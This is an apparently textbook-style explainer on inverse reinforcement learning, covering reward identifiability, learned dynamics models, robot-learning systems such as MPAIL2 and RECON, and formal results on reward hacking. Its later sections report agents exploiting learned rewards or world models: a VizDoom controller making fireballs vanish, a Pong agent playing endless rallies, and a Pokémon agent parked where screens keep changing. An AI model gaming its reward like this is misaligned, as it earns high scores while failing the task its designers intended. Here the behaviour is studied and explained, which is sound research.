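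Adding recordings from the original building doesn't necessarily help. If the reward can depend on the action, the rank test still guarantees a unique answer, which is now ln π. The equations return this answer because the person acts as if they liked the actions for their own sake. With a state-only reward, the two buildings give contradictory differences of 1 and −1, so the analyst can at least see that something is wrong.

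Skalse and Abate concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Villin and colleagues give a more reassuring bound for their own method, in which a misspecified demonstrator adds an error proportional to how far that person falls short of the assumed optimum. This keeps the added error small when the lapses are small, but it guarantees little in the swapped building, where the confused demonstrator earns 2.6 instead of 6.4.

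Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it is never possible to infer both a person's reward and their mistakes from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p, the planner, is whatever turns a reward into a policy, including every bias. An observer who knows the whole policy π knows only that p(R) = π. For any reward, some planner satisfies this equation, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces π.

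People normally deal with this kind of freedom by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any such program can be turned into a program for π with one more step, applying p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. But three absurd pairs are almost as simple as π:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
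- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

A sensible account of a person describes their goals, biases and limits separately. This makes it longer than any of these, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. Even if an observer found the sensible pair (p, R), flipping two signs would give another pair that is about as simple and fits equally well. In that second pair, the person wants the opposite of R and reliably does the worst thing for getting it.

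The reward in the second absurd pair is the one that Lazzati and Metelli obtain by averaging the feasible set for an optimal demonstrator, in the states the demonstrator visits. It is also the counterpart of ln π for someone who never varies their choice.

Demonstrations from more environments can rule out a reward like ln π if the person adapts to each one, but they cannot determine the reward's sign. Someone who wants B and plans well goes to B in both buildings, and so does someone who wants A but plans to minimize their own reward. If the person wants B, an agent trained on the second explanation would settle in A and earn a true return of 0.

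One weak point in the argument is that its measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. The true pair is the simplest in a language that gives it a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but reply that any reasonable language can express steps such as "take the negative" briefly, so a language would favour the true pair only if someone had built that pair into it.

In practice, nobody has to infer the reward from behaviour alone. Assuming a soft-optimal demonstrator already rules out the perverse planner, and researchers can relax that assumption gradually. Evans and colleagues allowed for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. Others learn the planner from data but assume that it is close to soft-optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann do not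 dispute that such methods can work on well-specified problems, but they argue that the assumption about the planner has to come from outside the demonstrations. They call it normative because it amounts to a judgement about what counts as a mistake.

Some researchers hope to derive that judgement from biology, by treating biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. They find it more promising that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Most observers would say that the person in the swapped building is confused about the actions, not that they prefer A. A program needs some of the assumptions those observers share to reach the same conclusion.

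## Using a learned dynamics model to infer the reward

The calculations in the two rooms used known dynamics. Most real problems require learning the dynamics as well as the reward. Learning both combines model-based and inverse reinforcement learning.

### Planning in reverse

Planning takes a reward and the dynamics and produces a policy:

(r, P, γ) → π

Inverse reinforcement learning holds the dynamics and the discount factor fixed and works backwards:

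(π, P, γ) → every r that would have led to π

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes inverse reinforcement learning as reversing the learner's input and output. A reward function determines one soft-optimal policy, but inferring the reward from a policy leaves a set of feasible reward functions. Both calculations require the transition dynamics P.

Most inverse methods either take the transition probabilities P from an exact table or run policies in the environment, which can take thousands of attempts. A dynamics model fitted to recorded transitions can be used in place of the environment.

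### A planning problem inside every update

Each change to the candidate reward usually requires planning again. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one sweep of the simplest planning method takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, a sweep takes about a billion operations. If γ is 0.99, each sweep may remove only 1% of the remaining error, so reducing the error a hundredfold can take about 460 sweeps.

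Learning the dynamics through interaction can take many trials. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a tree in which the expert always takes the leftmost path. Even if the current reward is high on that path and low everywhere else, an ordinary learner has to try the other paths to find out that they are bad. A tree with two branches at each of 20 levels has about a million paths.

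*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reduces this search by starting the learner's practice runs in states from the demonstrations. The number of interactions then grows only polynomially with the length of the task. The method must be able to put the agent into any chosen state, which is possible in most simulators but not on most physical robots. A learned dynamics model also makes this possible, because an imagined rollout can start from any recorded state.

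### Whether the inverse problem needs more data

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, concluded that it is not much harder. In their main online setting, the learner explores an unknown environment and sees what the expert would do in each state it visits. It then has to estimate the whole feasible set, not just one reward from it. To get the values under every such reward within ε, it needs a number of runs of order

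S²A · H⁴ / ε²

where S, A and H are again the numbers of states, actions and steps per run. The dependence on S and A is the same as in Jin and colleagues' result for reward-free exploration. This is because the algorithm first explores without a reward, then calculates the feasible rewards from the estimated dynamics and the expert's actions.

As in that problem, one factor of S comes from covering many rewards at once. If the designer has narrowed the rewards to a short list, the logarithm of the list's length replaces that factor. Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound, but it matches the dependence on S only when there are at least as many actions as states. Most environments have far more states than actions, so a better algorithm may still exist.

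With a fixed set of recordings, the number of actions is replaced by a coefficient that measures how well the recordings cover the policy of interest. The coefficient is at most 1 if the recordings come from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state and the analyst asks only about that expert's behaviour. If the policy goes anywhere the recordings don't cover, the coefficient is infinite and there is no guarantee. The recordings may also not determine the feasible set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) cites work that instead estimates one set inside the feasible set and another that contains it, and proves that these are the tightest such sets anyone can learn from the data.

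### How an error in the dynamics becomes an error in the reward

Suppose the analyst's model wrongly says that "move" from A works only half the time and otherwise leaves the person in A. The demonstrator still chooses "move" 71.1% of the time, so the log-odds are still 0.9. Under the wrong model they must equal

0.9 × [½V(A) + ½V(B) − V(A)] = 0.45 × (V(B) − V(A))

The value gap between the rooms is therefore 2 instead of 1. The analyst infers that someone who attempts an unreliable move so often must strongly want to be in B.

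If the model is right about room B, the choices made there still imply a gap of 1. No reward that depends only on the room fits both figures, so the analyst can tell that something is wrong. If the model makes the same mistake about "move" in both rooms, both sets of choices imply a gap of 2, so the fit is perfect and the analyst gets no warning.

In that second case, the inferred reward difference is 1.1, and the true difference is 1. When moves often fail, people stay longer wherever they are, so a modest difference in reward adds up to a large difference in value. A soft-optimal agent with the inferred reward and the true dynamics would choose B 72.9% of the time. The large error in the dynamics does almost no harm here, because the assumption that the reward depends only on the room limits how much the error can distort the inferred reward.

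Without that assumption the error can be much larger. For any state values V̂ that the method settles on, the reward it infers is ln π(a | s) + V̂(s) − γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′). Subtracting the shaping term that V̂ produces under the true dynamics changes no policy and leaves

ln π(a | s) + γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V̂(s′)

In this environment ln π is equivalent to the true reward, so the second term is the error. This term is the error in the dynamics multiplied by the learned values, which the demonstrations do not limit. Suppose "move" from A always works but has a 99% success rate in the model, and the learned value gap is 1,000. The agent then receives a spurious reward of 0.9 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 9 for choosing "move" in A.

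Skalse and Abate proved a general result of this kind for rewards that can also depend on the next state. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. If the assumed dynamics differ even slightly from the true ones, the usual models of a demonstrator cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. They had presumed in their earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that similar dynamics would lead to similar rankings. Restricting the rewards that the method can return may avoid the problem, but only if the true reward is still among them.

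Other results are more reassuring because they bound the rewards, and therefore the values, which limits how much return a policy can lose. This doesn't help with Skalse and Abate's measure, which ignores scale. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) uses a learned dynamics model in its shaping term and proves that the performance loss goes to zero as the model's error does. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) derived a tight bound on the performance loss of a learner whose environment differs from the expert's.

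Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how the loss depends on the discount factor. The expert's return and the learner's differ by at most

ε_π / (1 − γ) + γ(C + 1)R_max √(2ε_P) / (1 − γ)²

ε_π measures how badly the learned policy predicts the expert's actions, and ε_P measures how badly the model predicts the transitions that follow them. R_max bounds the reward plus an entropy bonus, and C bounds how much the learner's and the expert's visits to each state and action differ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the policy term by 10 and the dynamics term by 110.

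### When the demonstrator's own model is wrong

In these calculations, the dynamics determine both what happens after an action and what the demonstrator expected to happen. The demonstrator's choices depend only on the expectation. In the swapped building, a demonstrator who hasn't heard about the swap still takes "move" in A to reach B. An analyst who uses that person's beliefs to infer the reward, and the true dynamics to plan with it, gets both the reward and the plan right.

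Recordings show what happened but not what the person expected to happen. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* that choices carry information about the dynamics as well as the reward, because the policy depends on both. In their tests, estimating the two together made better use of limited data.

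If beliefs can be wrong, however, joint estimation is ambiguous. A person who keeps buying lottery tickets may care a lot about winning or may overestimate the chance of it. Wei and colleagues note that without further restrictions, nobody can distinguish a high reward from overly optimistic beliefs about the dynamics.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) resolves the ambiguity with tasks whose reward the analyst already knows. If someone asks the person in the swapped building to go to B, and the person takes "move" in A, the person evidently believes the actions work as before. The program fits a separate table or network of Q values for each known task, but a single model of the person's beliefs for all of them. It adjusts the Q values and the belief model to make the observed actions as likely as possible while keeping the soft-optimal equations true. It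 then uses the fitted beliefs to infer the reward in new tasks.

One known task isn't enough to infer what a person believes about the dynamics, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain almost anything they did in it. Using several tasks with different goals rules out this explanation, and so can restricting the believed next states to ones that are reachable in reality.

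In a simulated grid, ordinary maximum-entropy inference failed to learn the reward of a user with mistaken beliefs about the dynamics when it assumed the true dynamics, but it succeeded when it used the fitted beliefs. Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The fitted beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. A program could then help the players by inferring where each one was trying to go and choosing the action that would get them there under the real physics. The method assumes that beliefs stay fixed, so it would misinterpret the actions of someone who corrected their beliefs after a couple of tries.

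Wei and colleagues instead set in advance how accurate they expect the expert's beliefs to be. For each recorded step, they maximise

ln π(a | s) + λ ln P̂(s′ | s, a)

where π is the soft-optimal policy for the current reward and the believed dynamics P̂. With a small λ, P̂ can depart from the recorded transitions if that helps to explain the choices. With a large λ, it has to agree with them.

A large λ has the useful side effect of training the policy against something close to the worst case in unfamiliar states, without a separate penalty. Fitting the reward involves lowering the learner's own imagined return, and this method does so by changing the dynamics as well as the reward. The recorded transitions constrain P̂ where there are data, but elsewhere it can predict transitions that lead to lower returns. On simulated robots, this method outperformed the best earlier methods that learned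 only from recordings.

### Inferring a reward from recordings alone

The more common procedure fits the dynamics first and then leaves them alone. Zeng, Li and colleagues published an influential version in 2023, *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*. It needs two sets of data, a small one of expert demonstrations and a larger one of transitions that can come from anyone. The program works as follows:

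1. Train several neural networks on the transitions. Each one predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is.
2. Define a penalty U(s, a) that becomes more negative as the predicted uncertainty grows.
3. Improve the policy a little on imagined rollouts, using r̂ + U as the reward.
4. Take one expert run and one imagined run. Change r̂ to raise the total for the expert's run and lower it for the imagined one.
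5. Return to step 3.

Step 4 is the maximum-entropy update, which compares the demonstrations with imagined rollouts of the policy. Steps 3 and 4 alternate, so the program doesn't have to solve a complete planning problem for each reward. The reward has to change more slowly than the policy so that the policy can adapt to it.

The expert's runs come from the real dynamics and the policy's runs from the learned ones. Zeng and colleagues worked out what this mismatch does to the likelihood of the demonstrations. The program maximises an approximation, which differs from the true likelihood by

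γ / (1 − γ) × the expert's average of Σ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

Again the dynamics error multiplies the values, but the average covers only the states and actions that the expert visits. The transition data therefore have to be good only there, which greatly reduces the amount of data to collect. However, the guarantee concerns how well the reward explains the expert, and provides little information about the reward in places the expert never went.

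The penalty makes r̂ less reliable in states that the data didn't cover. Where U is strongly negative, the policy stays away regardless of r̂. Imagined runs then rarely pass through those states, so step 4 rarely lowers r̂ there. Someone who later uses r̂ without the penalty could find that it assigns them high rewards.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with the same expert demonstrations but different transition data. The table gives the average return as a percentage of the expert's.

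| Source of the transitions | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half-trained policy | 70 | 63 | 74 |
| Everything recorded while training that policy | 87 | 76 | 74 |
| The half-trained policy and an expert | 95 | 92 | 78 |
| None (behaviour cloning) | 80 | 37 | 43 |

Behaviour cloning, in the last row, trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly. For HalfCheetah, better transition data raised the result from 63% to 92% with no extra demonstrations. The gain was much smaller for Walker2d. On Hopper, training on the inferred reward did worse than behaviour cloning when the transitions came only from the half-trained policy.

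Zeng and colleagues also used the reward learned from the best transition data to label another set of transitions for the same robot. A policy trained on those labels did about as well as one from the full procedure. The reward was therefore usable with new data from the same dynamics, but this doesn't test whether it would work under different dynamics.

### MPAIL2: learning everything on a real robot

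Recordings are not always available for the robot in question, and demonstrations sometimes contain no actions. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, describe a system called MPAIL2 that learns from observations of the task and its own practice. It starts with no trained networks, no simulator and no reward. The cycle is:

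1. The robot attempts the task and stores its observations and actions.
2. An encoder and a dynamics model learn together to predict the next several latent states from the stored actions.
3. A reward model learns to give higher scores to pairs of successive states from the demonstrations than to pairs from the robot's own experience.
4. A value network learns to estimate long-run reward, and a policy trains on imagined rollouts.
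5. For the next attempt, a planner samples many action sequences, some of them from the policy. It runs each through the dynamics model, adds up the predicted rewards and the value of the final state, and combines the best sequences into a plan.

The reward model scores pairs of states because the demonstrations contain no actions. Training it does not change the encoder. When Han and colleagues let the reward and value training change the encoder as well, the latent states collapsed in four of five runs, and the reward model could no longer distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts.

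The planner matters most early on, while the reward is still changing quickly and the policy lags behind it. At that stage, acting on the plan succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than acting on the policy alone. Once the reward had settled, the policy did better than the planner.

Han and colleagues carried out 96 training runs on real robot arms, with three random seeds and 50 trials per task. The robot had 10 demonstrations for pushing a block, 10 for picking and placing an object, and 15 for putting a mug on a plate. Learning to pick and place took under 40 minutes. The table gives success rates in percent at the best saved checkpoint, with the last checkpoint in brackets where it differs.

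| Method | Block push | Pick and place | Mug on plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2 | 100 (62) | 82 (68) | 55 (35) |
| Without the planner | 64 (34) | 16 | 4 (2) |
| Without the planner or the dynamics model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning, with actions | 94 | 12 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning, with rewards and actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner can't run without a dynamics model, so the table has no row for removing only the model. For pick and place, removing the planner lowered the score by 66 points, and removing the model as well lowered it by the remaining 16.

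Reinforcement learning scored zero on the real robots because it had only as much practice as MPAIL2, which wasn't enough for it to learn from images. The same program reached about 60% on a simulated block-pushing task when it received the exact state instead of images, so the zeros don't mean that a given reward is useless.

The choice of checkpoint affects the comparison more. The system saved a checkpoint every 10 episodes, and Han and colleagues later tested these checkpoints and reported the best result. Some of the best checkpoint's advantage is luck. If five checkpoints all had a true success rate of 70% and the team tested each one 50 times, the best would score about 77% on average. Behaviour cloning has only one result per task, so it doesn't benefit from this selection.

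At the last checkpoint, behaviour cloning beats MPAIL2 by 94% to 62% on block pushing, and the two are level on the mug. MPAIL2 keeps a large lead only on pick and place, by 68% to 12%. Selecting a checkpoint also requires someone to judge which attempts succeeded, so the 82% depends on success labels even though MPAIL2 trained without any reward labels.

The transfer result also depends on which checkpoint is used. Han and colleagues started some runs with networks already trained to push the block in the opposite direction. These runs peaked at 90% after about 20 minutes, while runs from scratch took 50 minutes to reach 88%. By the last checkpoint, the transferred runs had fallen to 64% and those from scratch to 80%.

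### Exploring where the policy can recover

MPAIL2 improves its dynamics model with data from its own attempts. If a learner also penalises uncertainty, as Zeng and colleagues do, it learns less about the dynamics from practice, because its policy avoids the states that the model predicts badly and so never collects the data that would improve those predictions. A gust of wind or a slow motor can still put the agent into one of those states.

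Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, address this with RECON, which trains a second policy just to collect data. Both policies share a dynamics model and a discriminator D, which scores resemblance to the demonstrations as in GAIL. If U now stands for the disagreement among several dynamics networks, a positive number, the two policies maximise

main policy: D − 10U

explorer: D + 10U × G

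G measures whether the main policy could recover from the last state of the explorer's imagined rollout. To calculate it, the program lets the main policy continue from that state for five imagined steps. G is high if the discriminator's score returns to the main policy's usual level in the last three steps. The explorer therefore looks for states that are unfamiliar but close enough to the task for the main policy to recover. In a 500-step episode, the explorer acts for 15 stretches of 10 steps and the main policy acts for the rest. After training, only the main policy is used.

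Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, an earlier method whose main policy has the same objective but collects all its own data. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds, in normal conditions and with a delay that neither had met in training:

| Simulated task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL, delay | RECON, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 41 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| U-Maze | 40 | 45 | 37 | 44 |
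| Close a faucet | 30 | 70 | 5 | 85 |
| Press a handle | 75 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Open a drawer | 100 | 100 | 95 | 97 |
| Hammer a nail | 0 | 3 | 8 | 26 |

The gains are large in PointMaze and the faucet task, and small or absent in several other tasks. In PointMaze, CMIL's agent tended to take turns too fast and hit the wall, because it had little data on how to recover. RECON's model predicted expert runs there with 38% less error. Its error on its own stored data was 25% higher, probably because those data included more unusual situations.

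An explorer that sought uncertainty without the factor G did worse later in training, most clearly in PointMaze and on a walking robot. It spent its time on states that were new but irrelevant to the task. RECON avoids this only to the extent that G is accurate. Because G comes from imagined steps and a learned score, it is least reliable far from the existing data.

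## Where the trained policy exploits the learned reward

Suppose the two-room building has a third room, C, which the agent can enter from A or B. Nobody collected labels in C. Its true reward is −1 per step, but a reward model outputs a number for any input, and for C it happens to output 1.5. With γ = 0.9, staying in C has a predicted return of 15, against 10 for staying in B. An agent trained on r̂ therefore goes to C and stays there, where its true return is −10. The reward model is exactly right about A and B, but this doesn't help because the trained agent leaves both rooms.

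Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy scores better on the learned reward while doing worse on the true one. Model exploitation is the same failure with the learned dynamics in place of the learned reward. Neither term implies that the agent has noticed an error, since training just moves the policy towards higher predicted returns.

### Why training finds the errors

A state's predicted return can be high because the state is good or because the learned models overrate it, and training doesn't distinguish the two cases. The danger of choosing an overrated state grows with the number of options that training can search. Suppose the building has 100 unvisited rooms, each with a true reward of −1, and the errors of r̂ in these rooms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then r̂ is about right on average, but the largest of the 100 errors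 is typically about 2.5, so the policy goes to a room with a predicted reward of about 1.5. With only ten unvisited rooms, the largest error is typically about 1.5, and the policy still chooses B.

More data reduce the error. If a team averaged 100 labels per room, and each label had a standard deviation of 1, the largest error would be only about 0.25, and the best-looking room would have a predicted reward of about −0.75. Policies therefore tend to find errors where there were few data. *RENEW* makes the same point about dynamics models, whose exploitable errors are concentrated where the training data cover few transitions.

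If r̂ were instead far too low in room B, the error would make the policy miss a good room rather than draw it into a bad one.

The problem can also get worse as training goes on. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on video models of robots, points out that as a policy improves, its actions drift away from those in the model's training data. This drift adds to the errors that already build up over a long rollout.

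### What each approach leaves open

Even if every label is accurate, a fitted reward model extrapolates beyond its labels, as in room C. The curiosity bonuses that agents use before they have a reward can also go wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, including Whidden's account of an agent that played Pokémon Red. Whidden rewarded the agent for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. The agent soon went outdoors, but then stayed in a corner of the first town where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Raising the threshold for novelty fixed this.

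A dynamics model can predict impossible transitions. Suppose r̂ is correct and a fourth room, D, is worth 3 per step, but its door is locked. Nobody in the recordings tried the door, and P̂ predicts that it opens. From A, going to D has a predicted return of 0.9 × 30 = 27. The policy pushes at the door forever and earns 0, when it could have earned 9 by going to B. Better reward labels wouldn't help. Wrong dynamics can also cause harm without any search for errors to exploit. *RENEW* cites a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and drove on, dragging the person.

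An inferred reward has some protection against overrating room C. If the demonstrator could have entered C but never did, that counts as evidence against C under a soft-optimal model. In maximum-entropy training, a policy that goes to C visits it more often than the demonstrator does, so the next update lowers r̂ there. This protection disappears if C wasn't part of the building during the demonstrations, or if the practice policy never reached it. An inferred reward can also contain shaping left over from the old dynamics, which is why the agent using ln π went to the wrong room after the actions swapped.

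A new policy trained on a GAIL discriminator's scores can also learn the wrong behavior. In the example where the demonstrator spends 64% of discounted time in B, if the current policy always goes to B, it spends 90% of its discounted time there. The best discriminator then outputs 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.90), about 0.42, in B and 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.10), about 0.78, in A. The higher score in A helps correct the current policy, which visits A less often than the demonstrator does. But a new policy trained on the frozen scores would stay in A forever and earn a true return of 0. An AIRL score carries a similar risk if training stops before the policy matches the demonstrator.

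Methods that learn both the dynamics and the reward can be exploited in all these ways. The errors can also combine. A policy may reach an imagined state that could never occur, and the reward model then has to score a state unlike any in its training data.

### When a learned reward counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J_r(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward r. In a given environment, the rewards r and r̂ are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

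J_r(π) < J_r(π′) and J_r̂(π) > J_r̂(π′)

The learned reward r̂ and the true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π increases the return under r̂ but decreases the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If r̂ counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two more. If r̂ counts both the attic and the bedroom, a set of rooms that scores higher than another is never worth less to the owner, so r̂ is unhackable.

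Ignoring small differences in value can also make a learned reward hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and r̂ values all three equally, r̂ is unhackable. But if the kitchen is really worth 3, r̂ wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

### Why nearly every imperfect model is exploitable

The unhackable examples work only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability, and r̂ omits only the kitchen. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true reward of 1 but a reward of 0 under r̂. Cleaning only the attic, with probability ½, has an expected reward of ½ under both. The two reward functions rank these policies in opposite orders, so r̂ is hackable.

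Skalse and colleagues proved that, on any set of policies that contains an open subset, two non-trivial rewards are always hackable unless they are equivalent. A reward is trivial if every policy in the set has the same return under it, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the set in the same order. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in the action probabilities.

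*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the definition and the theorem to dynamics. It keeps the reward fixed and calls a pair of dynamics models, P and P̂, exploitable if there are two policies that rank in opposite orders under P and P̂. On any set of policies that contains an open subset, every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of dynamics models is exploitable.

The intuition comes from comparing the gradients of the true and learned returns. At any policy, the gradient of a return is the change in action probabilities that raises that return fastest. If both gradients are nonzero and point in different directions, some small change raises the learned return and lowers the true one. The policies before and after that change are a pair that meets the definition. To rule out such pairs, the gradients must point in the same direction at every policy where both are nonzero,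 and then the two returns rank all policies the same way.

The last step was hard because return isn't linear in the transition probabilities, whereas Skalse and colleagues could use its linearity in the reward. With finitely many states and actions, return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so what holds in a small region of policies extends to all of them.

The theorem still applies when bad or erratic policies are excluded. It holds for the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, and for the set of policies that choose one action in each state at least 99% of the time.

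Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never randomise, some non-trivial reward is always unhackable without being equivalent to the true one. (The 2026 paper adds a condition that their proof needed, which excludes only degenerate cases.) The choice of such rewards can be very limited. They worked through an environment laid out like the two rooms, which has four policies that never randomise. For any reward that ranks all four differently, a simplified version can treat only one particular pair as equal, because making three equal makes all four equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample showing that dynamics models don't have even this guarantee.

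### From wrong dynamics to a wrong reward

Every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. Suppose π is better than π′ under the true dynamics, but π′ is better under the learned dynamics P̂. Define a new reward for each state-action pair as how often π′ visits it minus how often π does, both under the true dynamics. The return of π′ under this reward exceeds that of π by the sum of the squares of these differences, which is positive. So the new reward, used with perfect dynamics, would also lead to choosing π′ over π.

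A reward model can misrank policies in ways that no dynamics model can. Suppose the true reward is 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for pressing the right one, wherever the agent is. A reward model that swaps these values ranks "always right" above "always left". An error in the dynamics model can't cause this mistake, because neither policy's return depends on where the agent ends up. A learned reward can therefore be exploitable even when the simulator is perfect.

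### How little the theorems say about the loss

Under the definitions, a reversal of any size counts. Suppose r̂ is correct in the two rooms except for a bonus of 0.01 whenever the agent stays where it is. Starting in A, an agent that moves at every step has a return of 4.74 under both rewards. An agent that leaves A with probability 9.9% at each step and then stays in B has a true return of 4.71 but a return of 4.81 under r̂. The two rewards rank these agents in opposite orders, so r̂ is hackable, even though the best policy under both rewards is to go to B and stay there.

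Gradients explain why this is common. If the true and learned gradients are one degree apart, only a step almost at right angles to both can raise one return and lower the other. Training normally follows the learned gradient, which in this case also raises the true return.

The definition also counts behaviour that has a high true return and a low learned one. Training on r̂ is unlikely to find such behaviour if it is complicated. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed rewards by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

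Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition closer to what a designer worries about, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Given a reference policy under which r̂ and r are correlated, the learned reward r̂ is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. By this definition, the bonus for staying put does not make r̂ hackable, but the reward it assigns to room C does. Suppose the reference policy is that of the demonstrator who chooses B 71.1% of the time and never enters C. r̂ equals r everywhere this demonstrator goes. Starting from A, the demonstrator gets a true return of 6.4, while the policy that maximises r̂ goes to C and gets −9.

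### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a condition that rules out large reversals. Suppose a designer can tolerate reversals up to some size ε. A larger one would need two policies whose returns differ by more than ε under both the true and the learned dynamics, but in opposite directions. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the total variation distance between P and P̂ in the worst state and action, which is the largest share of probability that P̂ puts on the wrong next states. No reversal larger than ε exists if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

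H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of 1 and a dynamics error of 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20) / 2 = 11. With an error of 0.0001, the square root is 200 and H = 101. Making the model a hundred times as accurate extends the policy's horizon only about ninefold, because errors build up over more steps when the horizon is longer.

Part of this effect comes from keeping the tolerance fixed. The highest possible return is 11 for the shorter horizon and 101 for the longer one, so a tolerance of 1 is much stricter for the longer horizon. If the tolerance rises in proportion, to about 9.2, an error of 0.001 is small enough for a horizon of 101.

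The formula is tight, so any longer horizon would be unsafe for at least one pair of models with the same δ. It is hard to use because δ is a worst case over all states and actions, including those that no sensible policy visits. The repaired maze models in *RENEW* predicted nearly all transitions correctly, but δ is 1 if a model assigns probability 1 to the agent walking through even one solid wall. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is then only 2, which is too short to find a way through a maze. The result also covers only errors in the dynamics, so it does not protect against a wrong r̂.

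### Fireballs and endless rallies

The best-known case of model exploitation is in *World Models* (2018), where Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. The game supplied no explicit reward, so they used the number of steps the agent survived, up to 2,100, as the reward. They recorded 10,000 runs of a random policy and trained a model to predict the next latent state and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model.

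*World Models* reports that, in early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it vanish. No movement can do this in the real game. The controller received the model's internal memory as an input, which made it easier to find actions that pushed the model into these states.

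Ha and Schmidhuber later varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its predictions are. The table gives the average number of steps survived.

| Temperature | In the learned model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy survived 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model were no better than random play. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller didn't need to find an exploit, because the model's monsters never fired whatever it did. Their failure to fire was a flaw in the model alone, unlike the vanishing fireballs, which appeared only because training had searched for behavior that produced them.

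The classic example of a policy exploiting a fitted reward comes from Pong. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model to comparisons between short clips of an agent's behaviour. They normally kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved, and the resulting Pong agent came close to one trained on the true score. In a variant where they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

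A program that knew the true score made the comparisons in this test, so labeling errors did not cause the failure. But the comparisons covered only a beginner agent's play. Such an agent probably loses many points and wins few, which leaves the reward model with little evidence about winning points.

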